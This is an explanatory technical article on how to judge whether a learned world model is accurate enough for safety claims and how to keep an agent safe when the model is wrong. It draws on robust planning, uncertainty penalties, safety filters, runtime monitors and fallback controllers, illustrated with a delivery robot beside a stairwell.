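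The system applies Bayesian inference to a list of theories, where the true theory starts with probability P(i*). Bengio and colleagues prove that the true theory's probability has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ × P(i*). If the data come from the true theory, 1 divided by that theory's probability doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ.

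Suppose the system keeps every theory whose current probability is at least α, where α is less than δ × P(i*). With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is then among those it keeps at every moment, so that

P(harm | true theory) ≤ the largest P(harm | theory) among the theories it keeps

Suppose the delivery robot again starts with equal confidence in a 0.001 and a 0.01 chance of a fall per step, and that δ is 5%, which makes α just under 2.5%. After 100 steps without a fall, the pessimistic theory still has a probability of 29%, so the system keeps it. The system therefore uses that theory's 9.6% chance of a fall on the short route and rejects the route.

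The pessimistic theory drops below the threshold only after about 405 steps without a fall. The system then relies on the other theory and accepts the route at a predicted risk of 1.0%. If the pessimistic theory is true, the chance of that many steps without a fall is 1.7%, which is within the 5% that the theorem allows.

All of this requires the true theory to be on the list. On a wet floor, which neither theory covers, the real risk on the short route is 40%, but the system can never predict more than 9.6%. Even a long series of falls would only make it more confident in the 0.01 theory.

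A longer list is more likely to include the true theory, but it also makes the system more cautious. With a million equally likely theories, α has to be below one in 20 million, so the system must consider even theories to which it assigns very low probability. If one of them predicts disaster from every action, the robot stays in its charging dock until the data rule that theory out.

### An agent inside the world it models

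There is a general reason to doubt that the true theory will be on an agent's list. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts the agents of standard theory with agents that are part of their environment. An agent larger than its environment could store an exact model of it, or even every possible model. An embedded agent can't straightforwardly do this, because an exact model of the whole environment would have to include a model of the agent, which alone would need to be as big as the agent.

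The difficulty affects even idealised agents with unlimited computing power. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers a class of environments that includes every one a computer program could simulate. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that an environment containing a second AIXI falls outside that class, because AIXI itself is too complex to belong to it. Theorems that assume the true environment is in the agent's class then no longer apply.

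AIXI also models its environment from the outside. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as believing that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. An agent with that belief can't foresee that an action might damage its own computer or change how it makes decisions. Those possible effects are among the facts that matter most in arguments about off switches and reward tampering.

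None of this rules out useful models, since a sound overapproximation doesn't need to be complete. But it must allow for the agent's own computation. If the delivery robot takes half a second to plan and keeps moving at 1.5 metres per second, it travels 75 centimetres before it can act on the new plan. If the model treats planning as instantaneous, the robot could be over the top stair by the time its planner outputs a command to brake. Including an upper limit on planning time in the model is enough to prevent this error without including a copy of the planner, provided that the real planner always stays within the limit.

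## How can one tell whether a model is accurate enough for a safety claim?

A model can be accurate enough for one safety claim but not for another, so the claim should first specify which events count as harm, over how many steps, and under which policy. For the delivery robot, the harm is a fall, the horizon is the ten steps of the short route, and the policy is the robot's usual way of driving. The owner's limit of 2% per trip determines the accuracy needed. The chance of a fall must be at most about 0.002 per step, because 1 − 0.998¹⁰ is 2.0%. Errors in the model of the lifts or the car park don't affect this claim.

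Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* bases oversight of a world model on how people use it, not on the type of model. The duty to validate the model starts when its output moves physical equipment, informs a safety decision or supports a certification.

A claim about a model's accuracy must also go no further than what was tested. In the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Xiaoma Wang and colleagues give the example of a model whose forecasts of pedestrians' positions are well calibrated up to three seconds ahead on city routes not used in training. That result doesn't show whether the planner keeps its distance from pedestrians or how often a car using the model would hit one.

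### What the common accuracy tests can support

A one-step test gives the model a recorded situation and action, then compares its prediction with what happened next. Because each prediction starts from a real situation, the test can't show how errors build up. A rollout test feeds the model's predictions back into it and compares the result with what happened after many steps.

Suppose a model misplaces the delivery robot by 1 centimetre at every step. If the errors point towards or away from the stairs at random, the prediction is typically about 5 centimetres off after 30 steps. If they always point the same way, it is 30 centimetres off, which is the distance from the top stair at which the robot brakes. The average one-step error is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show how far off a longer prediction will be.

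A ranking test runs the same plans from the same starting point in the model and in an independent reference, then checks whether their order changes. Xiaoma Wang and colleagues recommend such comparisons and call an error "decision-critical" if it changes a safety-relevant decision, such as which plan the planner selects or whether a plan is acceptable. The delivery robot's model puts the chance of a fall at 0.001 per step instead of 0.01, so a forbidden route looks acceptable. A model that put the chance at 0.02 would have a slightly larger error, but the planner would still correctly reject the route.

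| Test | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One-step error | A limit on accidents over a whole plan, if the error is small everywhere the plan goes | How errors build up, if only the average is known |
| Rollout error | Predictions over the tested number of steps, under the tested policy | Longer plans and other policies |
| Ranking error | The planner picks the best of the tested plans | Whether the best plan is safe enough, and whether a safer one was missing from the list |

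Dann and colleagues rank standards of model accuracy by strength. The strictest requires the model to match the probabilities of whole sequences of events under every policy, which would make it accurate enough to judge any safety claim. They consider this infeasible when there are many states, and prefer standards that focus on whatever affects a policy's value. Those standards are sensible for earning reward, but they suit a safety claim only if the reward includes the harm. At the weak end, a model only has to get the value of the best policy right, and two environments can share that value even when entirely different policies are good in each.

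### Testing where the planner will go

Test data usually come from the same logs as the training data, but a planner may reach situations those logs don't cover. The drawer-opening scorer was right on 88% of held-out comparisons, yet its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true results of the planner's proposals. A useful test is therefore to freeze the model, let the planner choose plans with it, and compare the model's predictions with what happens when those plans are carried out. The test has to be repeated after the model is retrained, because retraining can change which plans the planner chooses.

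Dann and colleagues build this into training. They treat learning a simulator as a game between a model M̂ and an opponent who picks policies:

minimise over M̂: the largest |V(π in M) − V(π in M̂)| over all policies π

A model can be trained against an opponent that searches for the policy whose value in the model differs most from its value in the true environment. Training then adjusts the model to shrink that difference. Ordinary training reduces only the average error over past data.

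Searching through all policies directly is difficult, but Dann and colleagues prove that solving an ordinary reinforcement learning problem can replace the search. The agent acts in the true environment, and its reward at each step is the size of the model's prediction error. The gap in value is at most a constant times the highest total reward that any policy can collect. An agent trained this way in the delivery robot's building would ignore parcels and drive along the stairwell, where the model is wrong. Engineers add the data it collects to the training set, retrain the model and search again. Dann and colleagues prove that a procedure of this kind converges. In their experiments on continuous control tasks, the method cut prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that mattered most to policies.

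The method has two drawbacks for a safety claim. The agent that looks for errors has to visit the hazards, so somebody must first make them harmless, for example by hanging a net in the stairwell. The method also looks for errors in predicted reward, while a safety test needs to find policies whose accident risk the model misjudges. The agent will look for those policies if the reward is 1 for a fall and 0 for everything else.

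### How many safe steps are enough?

With a net in place, the owner can count slips, meaning steps on which the robot would have fallen. If steps are independent and each has probability p of a slip, the chance of n steps without a slip is (1 − p)ⁿ.

At p = 0.002, the chance of getting through n = 1,500 steps without a slip is just under 5%, and it is lower for any larger p. So if the robot completes 1,500 steps without a slip, the owner can say with 95% confidence that the chance of a slip is at most 0.002 per step, which just meets the 2% limit.

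A good shortcut is that the test needs about 3/p steps. The number grows quickly for rarer harms:

| Acceptable risk per trip | Chance per step | Steps needed without a slip | Time at one step per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.002 | 1,500 | 25 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0001 | 30,000 | 8 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.000001 | 3 million | 35 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.0000001 | 30 million | Almost a year |

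Safe robots can fail this test too. If the true chance of a slip is 0.001 per step, the robot is well within the limit but has only a 22% chance of completing 1,500 steps without one. The owner could allow one slip, but the test would then need about 2,370 steps. The owner has to choose the rule beforehand, because extending the test until the result looks good makes it easier for a dangerous robot to pass.

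The calculation also assumes that steps are independent and conditions stay the same. Suppose again that the floor is wet one day in five, which raises the chance of a fall from 0.001 to 0.05 per step. If the owner does all 1,500 steps on a dry day, the test gives no information about wet days, when the risk on the short route is 40%. If the owner spreads them evenly over 14 days, there is a 96% chance that at least one day is wet, and the roughly 107 steps on that day would almost certainly include a fall.

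Counting whole trips avoids the assumption that steps within a trip are independent. If 149 independent trips pass without a fall, the owner can be 95% confident that the risk is at most 2% per trip. But the trips still have to represent the conditions in which the robot will work. If the owner lays polished stone on the landing or installs a new planner, the old trips no longer support that bound. Xiaoma Wang and colleagues likewise say that a report of "no collision observed" applies only to the tested version, controller, scenarios, environment and amount of exposure.

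Exposure is how often the system was at risk. If a log contains 100,000 steps without a fall, but only 100 of them were beside the stairwell, it rules out only a chance of falling above 3% per step there. The risk of a fall on the short route could still be as high as 26%.

None of these counts uses the world model. Enough safe trips could support a claim about the short route even if the model were badly wrong. The model is needed for routes nobody has tested and for harms too rare to count. For such rare harms, engineers can measure something that happens more often, such as how far the robot slides when it brakes. Suppose it slides an average of 19 centimetres in 50 test stops, with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. If stopping distances follow a normal distribution, the robot will slide more than 30 centimetres about once in 50 million stops. That estimate comes mainly from assuming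 a normal distribution, which 50 stops can't confirm that far from the average and which one patch of spilled oil would make false.

### What it means when several models agree

A common way to detect unreliable predictions before anyone acts on them is to train an ensemble, a group of models of the same kind, and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. *Learning to Plan Optimistically* (2020) makes the models differ by starting each with different random weights and shuffling the order of its data. Training pushes the models towards the same prediction where data are plentiful, but their predictions tend to differ in unfamiliar situations.

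Agreement can be misleading because models trained on the same data can share mistakes, as Bakshi and Bose's five scorers did. Disagreement can also fade during a rollout while the error grows. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the type of latent model that Dreamer uses. They trained it five times on each of four simulated tasks, together with an ensemble of five networks that predict the next latent state. They then ran 50-step rollouts from the situations where the ensemble agreed most and from those where it agreed least, and replayed the same actions in the simulator to compare the predicted body positions with the true ones.

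In the unfamiliar situations, disagreement started high but quickly fell to the level seen in familiar situations, even though the predicted positions kept drifting from the true positions. In the familiar situations, disagreement stayed low throughout, although errors built up too. The rollouts also overestimated reward, whereas predictions made with a new observation at every step were accurate.

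Berger and colleagues suggest that the model's rollouts drift back towards situations that are well covered in its training data, whether or not the real system goes there. Suppose the delivery robot is on a dimly lit landing that its logs hardly cover. After a few predicted steps, the rollout may show an ordinary corridor while the real robot is still beside the stairs. The ensemble was trained on many corridors, so its members' predictions agree despite the error.

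The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the growing error. It comes from two-dimensional plots of the rollouts, which Berger and colleagues describe as observations rather than definitive findings. They also used disagreement to pick the unfamiliar situations, so the experiment doesn't show how often an ensemble fails to detect one.

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They built a collection of 210 simulated tasks and trained a model with 350 million parameters, similar to Dreamer 4, on 200 of them. They then tested three warning signals that need no extra training:

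- how much a predicted latent state changes when the model turns it into an image and encodes that image again;
- how much the prediction moves while the model is refining it;
- how much predictions differ when the model starts from different random noise.

They divided each signal by the typical amount of motion in the task, because busy scenes raise all three. On about 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, higher signals tended to accompany worse rollouts. The rank correlation between each signal and rollout quality had a magnitude of about 0.80.

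They also used AUROC to measure how well the signals identify two specific failures. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Warning signal | Model ignores the action | Rollout no better than repeating the last frame |
|---|---|---|
| Change after re-encoding | 0.89 | 0.92 |
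| Movement during refinement | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Difference between random starts | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Amount of motion alone | 0.80 | 0.93 |

The signals clearly helped to detect ignored actions. For the other failure, measuring motion alone worked about as well.

Hansen and Wang argue that these failures come mainly from gaps in the data, and used the re-encoding signal to decide which data to collect. On the 10 tasks left out of training, planning with the model scored 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. After further training that included 50 runs per task chosen for a high signal, the score rose to 0.33. Data from experts or human players raised it to 0.36, while data from random actions lowered it to 0.23. Each score rests on only three episodes per task, and Hansen and Wang acknowledge that the results may not carry over to larger models or real robots.

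The two studies are compatible because they tested different things. Hansen and Wang asked which recorded sequences a model would get wrong, while Berger and colleagues followed the uncertainty through long rollouts in which the policy reacted to the model's own predictions, as happens when Dreamer learns. A strong warning is a good reason to test a situation or collect more data about it, but the lack of a warning is evidence of safety only if someone has measured how often the planner's plans fail without one.

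### Was the model at fault?

A plan can fail even when the model is accurate, because the planner may never have tried a good plan. Jia and colleagues devised a way to check for this on tasks with a known solution, such as a recorded demonstration. Their planners score each plan by the distance between its predicted outcome and an image of the goal. The researchers score the known solution the same way. If its distance is shorter than that of every recorded plan the planner tried, they label the case a search failure, since the planner would have preferred the solution if it had found it. Otherwise they label it a scoring failure.

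| Simulated task | World model | Search failures | Scoring failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | DINO-WM | 29 | 5 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | JEPA-WM | 23 | 5 |
| Getting through a door in a wall | DINO-WM | 19 | 6 |
| Moving objects with a robot arm | DINO-WM | 0 | 67 |

To check whether the cost formula or the predictions caused the failures in the arm tasks, the researchers applied the formula both to the images that the simulator actually reached and to the model's predictions of those images. The formula separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 on the actual images, but only 0.54 on the predicted ones, which is hardly better than guessing. The predictions were too inaccurate for an otherwise sound formula to work.

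A larger search may not be the right remedy. A search four times as large lowered the predicted cost in 108 of the 112 arm tasks, but the number that DINO-WM solved fell from 45 to 43. With JEPA-WM it rose from 27 to 34, which could be chance. In another test on 168 new arm tasks, the researchers retrieved 30 similar demonstrations for each task. Averaging them solved 127 tasks, while using a model to choose among them solved at most 87.

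Jia and colleagues stored the numbers in the block-pushing models less precisely to check that the labels depend on the model as well as the task. For DINO-WM, the share of failures due to scoring rose from 22% at full precision to 80% at 6 bits and 100% at 3 bits.

The method needs a known solution for every task, and the evidence for search failures comes from two simple two-dimensional tasks. It also covers plans that miss a goal, which is not the same as causing harm. But investigators could ask the same question after an accident. The delivery robot's planner had found the long route but scored the short one higher because the model underestimated the short route's risk. By this test, the fault was in the scoring, so a longer search would not have prevented the fall.

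### What assurance requires

Safety assurance means building justified confidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that besides accurate prediction, it needs explicit assumptions, limits on uncertainty, causal relationships and operating limits, which often remain outside the model. For example, a model may learn that collisions are more common when visibility is poor. An engineer also has to know what would happen if visibility got worse during a trip, and a correlation in past data may not be enough to predict that.

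Under a framework from Stanford Law School, the evidence should come before anyone relies on the model, because an error in a learned environment can spread to every system trained or certified in it. The framework calls for real-world tests before developers deploy a system trained in simulation, and for measurements at the limits of what the model can handle. It also requires a time-stamped record of what the system perceived, inferred and did, which would help trace the cause of an accident. Its closing questions include whether the transfer to real conditions has been independently tested and who can stop deployment if the evidence is inadequate.

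Neither article gives a required level of accuracy. That level has to come from the safety claim, as the figure of 0.002 per step came from the owner's 2% limit.

Xiaoma Wang and colleagues sort evidence into four levels, from the quality of predictions to safety in continued use. Applied to the delivery robot, they look like this:

| Level | Possible evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
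| Model | Predicted and counted slips agree beside the stairwell | Whether the planner uses the prediction correctly |
| Planning | The planner rejects routes whose measured risk exceeds 2% | Whether the robot carries out the plan as intended |
| Behaviour | 149 trips on the route without a fall | Other routes, floors and software versions |
| Operational | Records of alarms, interventions, recoveries and software updates over months of use | Conditions that have not yet occurred |

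Evidence at one level, such as the whole system, doesn't automatically establish anything at another, such as the learned model. The robot might complete 149 trips safely because people kept nudging it away from the edge, even though its model was wrong. Xiaoma Wang and colleagues therefore record separately whether a study tested the learned model, a neighbouring component such as a controller, or the whole system.

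The survey also asks researchers to name the source used to decide what counts as correct or safe. If that source is a simulator, it may leave out the same hazards as the model. The survey's template for a claim includes the operating conditions, the version, the measure, the test data and the highest level of evidence reached, and a claim missing any of these counts as incomplete. At the operational level, the survey found little direct evidence that follows a system through repeated updates. Most studies it examined tested a single detector, switch to a backup controller or release.

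## What can keep an agent safe when its model is wrong?

An agent will sometimes rely on a wrong prediction, however carefully engineers test its world model. Several methods aim to prevent harm when this happens. Each replaces the assumption that the model is correct with a weaker one, for example that the truth lies within certain limits or that errors will be noticed in time to prevent harm. Each also has a drawback, usually that the agent works more slowly, earns less reward or leaves some tasks unfinished.

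### Planning for the worst model in a set

In robust planning, the engineer gives the planner an uncertainty set, a collection of models that should include the true one. The planner looks for the policy that does best under the worst of them:

max over π of ( min over P in U of V(π, P) )

Here U is the uncertainty set and V(π, P) is the value of policy π if P is the transition function. If the true P is in U, the policy's real value can't be lower than the worst case the planner calculated.

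Suppose the delivery robot's engineer knows only that the chance of a fall beside the stairwell is between 0.001 and 0.012 per step. At the upper limit, the risk on the short route is 1 − 0.988¹⁰, or about 11.4%. That is far above the owner's limit of 2%, so the robot takes the long route. It makes the same choice without the limit if a delivery earns 1, a fall costs 1 and γ is 0.99:

| Route | Value if the chance is 0.001 | Value if the chance is 0.012 | Worst case |
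|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Long | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Robust planning doesn't correct a badly chosen reward, so if falls cost nothing, the planner still takes the short route.

Value iteration needs only one change to solve such problems. Where it used to average over the next states, it now uses the least favourable probabilities in the set:

new V(s) = max over a of ( min over P in U of [ r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ] )

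*Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) credits this method to 2005 papers by Garud Iyengar and by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui. The method is efficient if the set is rectangular. *The Geometry of Robust Value Functions* (2022) explains that in the strictest form of rectangularity, an imaginary opponent picks the worst probabilities independently for each state and action.

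Independence can make the worst case unrealistically bad. Suppose the robot's wheels pull slightly to one side, but the engineer doesn't know which. The stairwell is on the left for the first five steps of the short route and on the right for the other five. Whichever way the robot pulls, five steps carry a 0.012 chance of a fall and five carry a 0.001 chance, so the total chance is 6.3%. A rectangular set allows 0.012 at all ten steps and gives 11.4%, although no single wheel fault could cause that. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explains that planning with general uncertainty sets lacks the properties that make ordinary planning problems tractable, and that rectangularity restores efficient computation.

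A milder form, s-rectangularity, lets the opponent choose independently for each state but not for each action. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) notes that this limits the pessimism, but that every optimal policy may have to choose actions at random. Grand-Clément illustrates this with a small process in which one action leads to a good state with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. If p can be anything from 0 to 1, a policy that always takes the same action might never reach the good state, while one that tosses a coin reaches it half the time whatever p is. Grand-Clément adds that random choices can be hard to explain to practitioners, for instance in healthcare.

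Even this milder form has drawbacks. In an experiment from *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), an ordinary policy had a worst-case reward of 35.6 under a less restrictive set of models and 31.5 under an s-rectangular one. Planning against the s-rectangular set raised the worst case to 38.7, but according to the paper, the new policy may perform worse under other models in the set.

The guarantee also depends on the limits being right. On a wet floor, the real risk on the short route is 40%, above the guaranteed maximum of 11.4%. Wider limits would cover wet floors, but they can leave the robot without an acceptable plan, as any sound overapproximation can.

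### Penalties for uncertain predictions

Agents that learn offline have only a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything out before they are deployed. In 2020, two methods called MOPO and MOReL made such agents avoid actions that the recordings hardly cover. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward:

penalised reward = r(s, a) − λ × u(s, a)

Here u(s, a) is an estimate of the model's uncertainty, which MOPO obtains from an ensemble, and λ is the weight given to that estimate. MOReL instead divides situations into known and unknown. If a rollout enters an unknown situation, MOReL ends the rollout and applies a large penalty.

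If the penalty at each step is at least as large as the change in value that the model's error could cause, a plan's penalised value can't exceed its true value. Beside the stairwell, the robot's original model puts 0.009 of the probability on the wrong outcomes, and the best and worst outcomes of a step differ in value by at most 2, so a penalty of 0.018 per step is enough. It lowers the short route's predicted value from 0.89 to 0.72, just below the true 0.73, and the planner takes the long route instead.

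The method thus assumes that u is large wherever the model is wrong. Ensembles don't guarantee this, because their members can make the same mistake. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* reports that in a driving simulator, ensemble disagreement was no better than chance (AUROC 0.52) at flagging obstacles that the model had lost.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) treats such penalties for uncertainty as a softer form of robust planning and shows their drawback in a simple game. An agent can pull one of two levers, but its recordings contain only the first, which gives a reward half the time. The ensemble's uncertainty was about ten times as large for the unseen lever as for the familiar one, so an agent with a big enough penalty always pulled the familiar lever, even when the other was much better.

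The proposed alternative is a Bayesian agent, which trains on many plausible models, maximises its average reward across them, and uses what it observes to work out which one it is in. In the game, this agent tried the unseen lever and then settled on whichever lever was better. It lost a little reward when the unseen lever was worse and gained a lot when that lever was better.

For realistic tasks, Ni and colleagues built NEUBAY, which cuts off a rollout when the ensemble's uncertainty gets too high. Its rollouts typically lasted 64 to 512 steps, while earlier methods used short ones. Long rollouts reduced overestimation because the agent relied less on its learned estimate of the rewards after the rollout. Across 33 datasets, NEUBAY was competitive with the leading pessimistic methods and set new records on 7.

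Those scores measure average reward, which can be high even when a plan carries a serious risk. If the delivery robot assigns equal probability to chances of 0.001 and 0.012, the short route is worth 0.80 on average, so a planner that maximises average value takes it despite an average fall risk of 6.2%. A separate 2% limit on fall risk would rule the route out. Trying an unfamiliar action to see what happens also risks little when the action is pulling a lever, but beside a stairwell it could cause a fall.

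### Safety filters and the dynamics they need

Engineers can add a safety filter without changing how the agent plans. The filter checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces any action that it predicts would lead to failure. This can keep the agent safe even if the planner is complicated or unreliable, as long as the filter's own predictions are good enough.

One type of filter is a shield, which engineers compute in advance from a model with a limited number of states. The shield blocks every action after which the agent could no longer be sure of avoiding failure. The model doesn't have to describe everything the agent does exactly, but it must include the dangerous transitions that are possible. If the shield is built from a floor plan that omits a stairwell, for example, it won't block actions that would send the agent down the stairs.

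Control barrier functions work with continuous quantities such as distance. They give each state a number h, which is negative in forbidden states, and limit how quickly h may fall. In the version that Younger used for his navigation robot,

h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) × h(current state)

where α is 0.05 and h is the distance to the nearest hazard minus a margin. Suppose the delivery robot is 1 metre from the top stair and the margin is 30 centimetres, so that h is 0.70. In the next step, it may come at most 3.5 centimetres closer. The permitted approach shrinks with every step, so the robot never enters the margin.

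This holds only if the robot moves as predicted. If each step takes it 1 centimetre closer to the stair than predicted and it drives as close as the filter permits, it drifts 20 centimetres into the margin before the corrections balance the error, which leaves it 10 centimetres from the edge. With an error of 2 centimetres per step, it would drift 40 centimetres and go over the edge. A margin can make up for inexact dynamics, but whoever chooses it has to know how large the error can be.

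Younger built the condition into the planner instead of adding a separate filter. He states that his planner enforces safety in the learned model, not in the environment.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability asks how close to failure the agent will come if it does everything it can to stay safe from now on. Let l(s) be the current distance to failure. The safety value V then satisfies

V(s) = min( l(s), max over a of V(s′) )

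where s′ is the next state. If V is negative, no action can prevent a failure. The filter lets the planner act while V is above a chosen threshold, and otherwise takes the safest action available.

Suppose the filter uses the simulator in which the delivery robot stops within 19 centimetres. When the robot is 30 centimetres from the top stair, the filter calculates V as 11 centimetres and lets it continue. On the real, more slippery floor, the robot needs 57 centimetres to stop, so the true V is −27 centimetres. The robot was already bound to fall when it was half a metre from the edge.

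*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) points out that the classical safety proofs for barrier functions and reachability typically assume known dynamics and a well-specified set of failures. More recent filters learn the dynamics and the failures from recordings so that they can work from camera images. This makes them usable in more places, but they no longer have the known dynamics that the proofs relied on.

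### When the model errs on the safe side

A filter can tolerate a wrong model if the model's predictions still include what actually happens. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) make this condition precise in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, using a model that predicts a set of possible next states for each action. They call the model well calibrated if this set always contains the true next state, which makes the model a sound overapproximation.

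They then show that a weaker condition is enough. Let G(x) measure the danger in state x when the agent takes the best available action. It equals γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until a violation in the worst case, so it approaches 1 as a violation gets closer and is 0 if none will ever occur. Write F(x, u) for the set of predicted next states after action u, and x′ for the real next state. The agent stays safe if, for every state and action,

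the largest G(x̃) over all x̃ in F(x, u) ≥ G(x′)

The worst predicted outcome must be at least as bad as the real one. If the filter permits only actions whose worst predicted outcome has a danger of 0, the real next state also has a danger of 0. The agent can find another permitted action from that state, and the same reasoning applies at every later step.

If the model wrongly predicts that the delivery robot will slide over the edge if it brakes late, the only harm is that the filter forbids a safe action. If the model predicts a safe stop but the robot would slide over the edge, the condition fails.

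Checking the condition everywhere would require knowing the real next state for every action, which would mean already knowing the true environment. Learned models also may not err on the safe side by themselves. *ICAT* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that world models that generate video often play down or omit danger cues and the severe consequences of hazardous actions.

Deliberately making a model more pessimistic also has a drawback, which Yang and colleagues measured. Their agent starts in a small zone that it can prove safe, collects data there to narrow its predictions, and then enlarges the zone. To draw conclusions about places it hasn't visited, it needs a limit on how much the outcome can change between similar situations.

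In a simulated task with an object accelerating back and forth along a line, the true limit was 1.73. When the agent used that figure or 1.90, it eventually explored 100% of the largest possible safe zone. With 2.00, an overestimate of about 16%, it explored only 1.08%, because it was too cautious to collect the data that would have shown that so much caution was unnecessary. On a pendulum task with the standard settings, it explored about half of the largest possible safe zone.

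The agents never violated a safety constraint in these experiments. But the researchers built the initial model for the first task around the true dynamics, which guaranteed that it was well calibrated. An engineer with a real robot would have to establish calibration separately, for example by finding reasonable ranges for the robot's mass and friction.

### Replanning, monitors and a fallback

Many planners replan after every action, which stops small errors from adding up. If a model adds 1 centimetre of error to the delivery robot's predicted position at each step, a planner that starts each plan from the measured position still predicts the next position to within 1 centimetre.

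Replanning corrects the robot's estimate of where it is but leaves the model unchanged. On the slippery floor, the robot still uses a friction coefficient of 0.6 for every new plan, so even if it replans 100 times a second, every plan starts braking too late, at 30 centimetres from the edge.

A runtime monitor addresses this by comparing predictions with observations and reacting when they diverge. ModelPlex, which Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer developed, derives such a monitor from a safety proof. The engineer first proves a statement of this form:

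A → [α*] S

A describes the permitted starting conditions, and S is the safety condition. α is a program that describes one round of control decisions and physical motion, and α* means any number of rounds. The statement means that every run that starts in A stays safe.

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes how ModelPlex carries this conditional guarantee over to the real machine. ModelPlex turns the program α into a formula that a computer can check while the machine is running. The formula tests whether one round of α could have led from one measurement to the next. If it could, the proof covers what just happened. If it couldn't, the machine has departed from the model and needs a fallback. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the approach to systems that can't measure everything.

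For the delivery robot, the model could state that braking reduces the speed by at least 0.59 metres per second in every tenth of a second. On the slippery floor, the speed drops by only 0.20. The monitor therefore detects the problem after a tenth of a second of braking, but whether that helps depends on where the robot is:

| Where the robot starts to brake | Distance left when the monitor reacts | Distance still needed to stop | Result |
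|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm from the edge | 16 cm | 43 cm | Falls |
| 1 m from the edge | 86 cm | 43 cm | Stops in time |

A robot that briefly tests its brakes 1 metre from the stairs would discover the slippery floor in time. Some errors give no such warning. If the model underestimates the chance of a fall by a factor of ten, every step without a fall is still consistent with the model, and the first clear evidence of the error may be an accident.

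A monitor also has to interpret what it detects, since a surprising observation can mean that the model is wrong or that a sensor is faulty. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, 2026) uses surprise, as measured by a world model, to reject noisy sensor readings, which preserved performance in simulated driving when some sensors failed. Rejecting surprising readings would be dangerous if the sensor were working and the floor really had become slippery, because the robot would be discarding evidence that its model was wrong.

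The Simplex architecture, which Danbing Seto and colleagues described in 1998, provides a fallback. A sophisticated but unverified controller runs the machine most of the time, with a simple controller that engineers trust as backup. A switch hands control to the simple controller before the machine leaves the region from which that controller can recover. Engineers then don't have to prove that the sophisticated controller is safe over its whole run. In some versions, checking the next couple of steps is enough, because the switch can act at any time.

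This moves the assumption to the switch and the simple controller. Both depend on a correct estimate of the region from which the agent can recover, and for the delivery robot that region depends on its stopping distance. If engineers calculated the region with a friction coefficient of 0.6 and the floor is more slippery than that, the switch will hand over control too late. Stopping must also be safe, which it is in an office corridor but wouldn't be for an aircraft. Engineers have to build a second controller, and the agent performs worse whenever the switch hands over control unnecessarily.

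### A filter that reacts to missed predictions

Cao and Bansal combine monitoring with a safety filter. Their filter becomes more cautious when the world model's predictions miss what the robot then observes. It works with the latent states of a Dreamer-style model and goes through the same steps each time the robot acts:

- The world model predicts the next latent state, and an encoder infers the actual one from the new camera images. The distance between the two is the prediction error.
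- The filter uses recent errors to choose a radius. When an error exceeds the radius, the next radius tends to be larger; when predictions are good, it shrinks.
- The filter searches all latent states within that radius of the next prediction for the one with the lowest safety value.
- If even that value is above a threshold, the planned action goes ahead. Otherwise a learned safety policy takes over.

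The safety value comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability and is learned inside the world model. The radius has an upper limit, which the researchers set using the errors from a separate set of runs. At the start, when the filter has few errors to work from, it uses this limit as the radius.

They first tested their filter on a simulated car that steers around obstacles. The world model learned from 1,500 runs on a normal surface, and they then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. They compared their filter with three others. LatentSafe doesn't adapt. UNISafe, from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters* (2025), treats states as unsafe when an ensemble disagrees about them. ACoFi adapts when the learned safety value is inconsistent with its own later estimates.

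All three let the car collide. The ensemble's disagreement stayed below its alarm threshold until the collision, and was about the same inside the slippery zone as outside it. All the members had learned the normal speed, so they agreed on the wrong prediction. ACoFi's signal stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, because the safety value and the estimates it was checked against came from the same wrong model and were consistent with each other. The prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone, and the new filter steered the car away from the obstacle.

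The second test used a simulated robot arm that had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The model learned from 3,000 runs, 1,286 of which ended in failure. With only the model's ordinary errors, the new filter had the fewest failures and about the same success rate as the others. The researchers then made the model worse by changing the length of its time steps or feeding it delayed images. The new filter then had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe and ACoFi.

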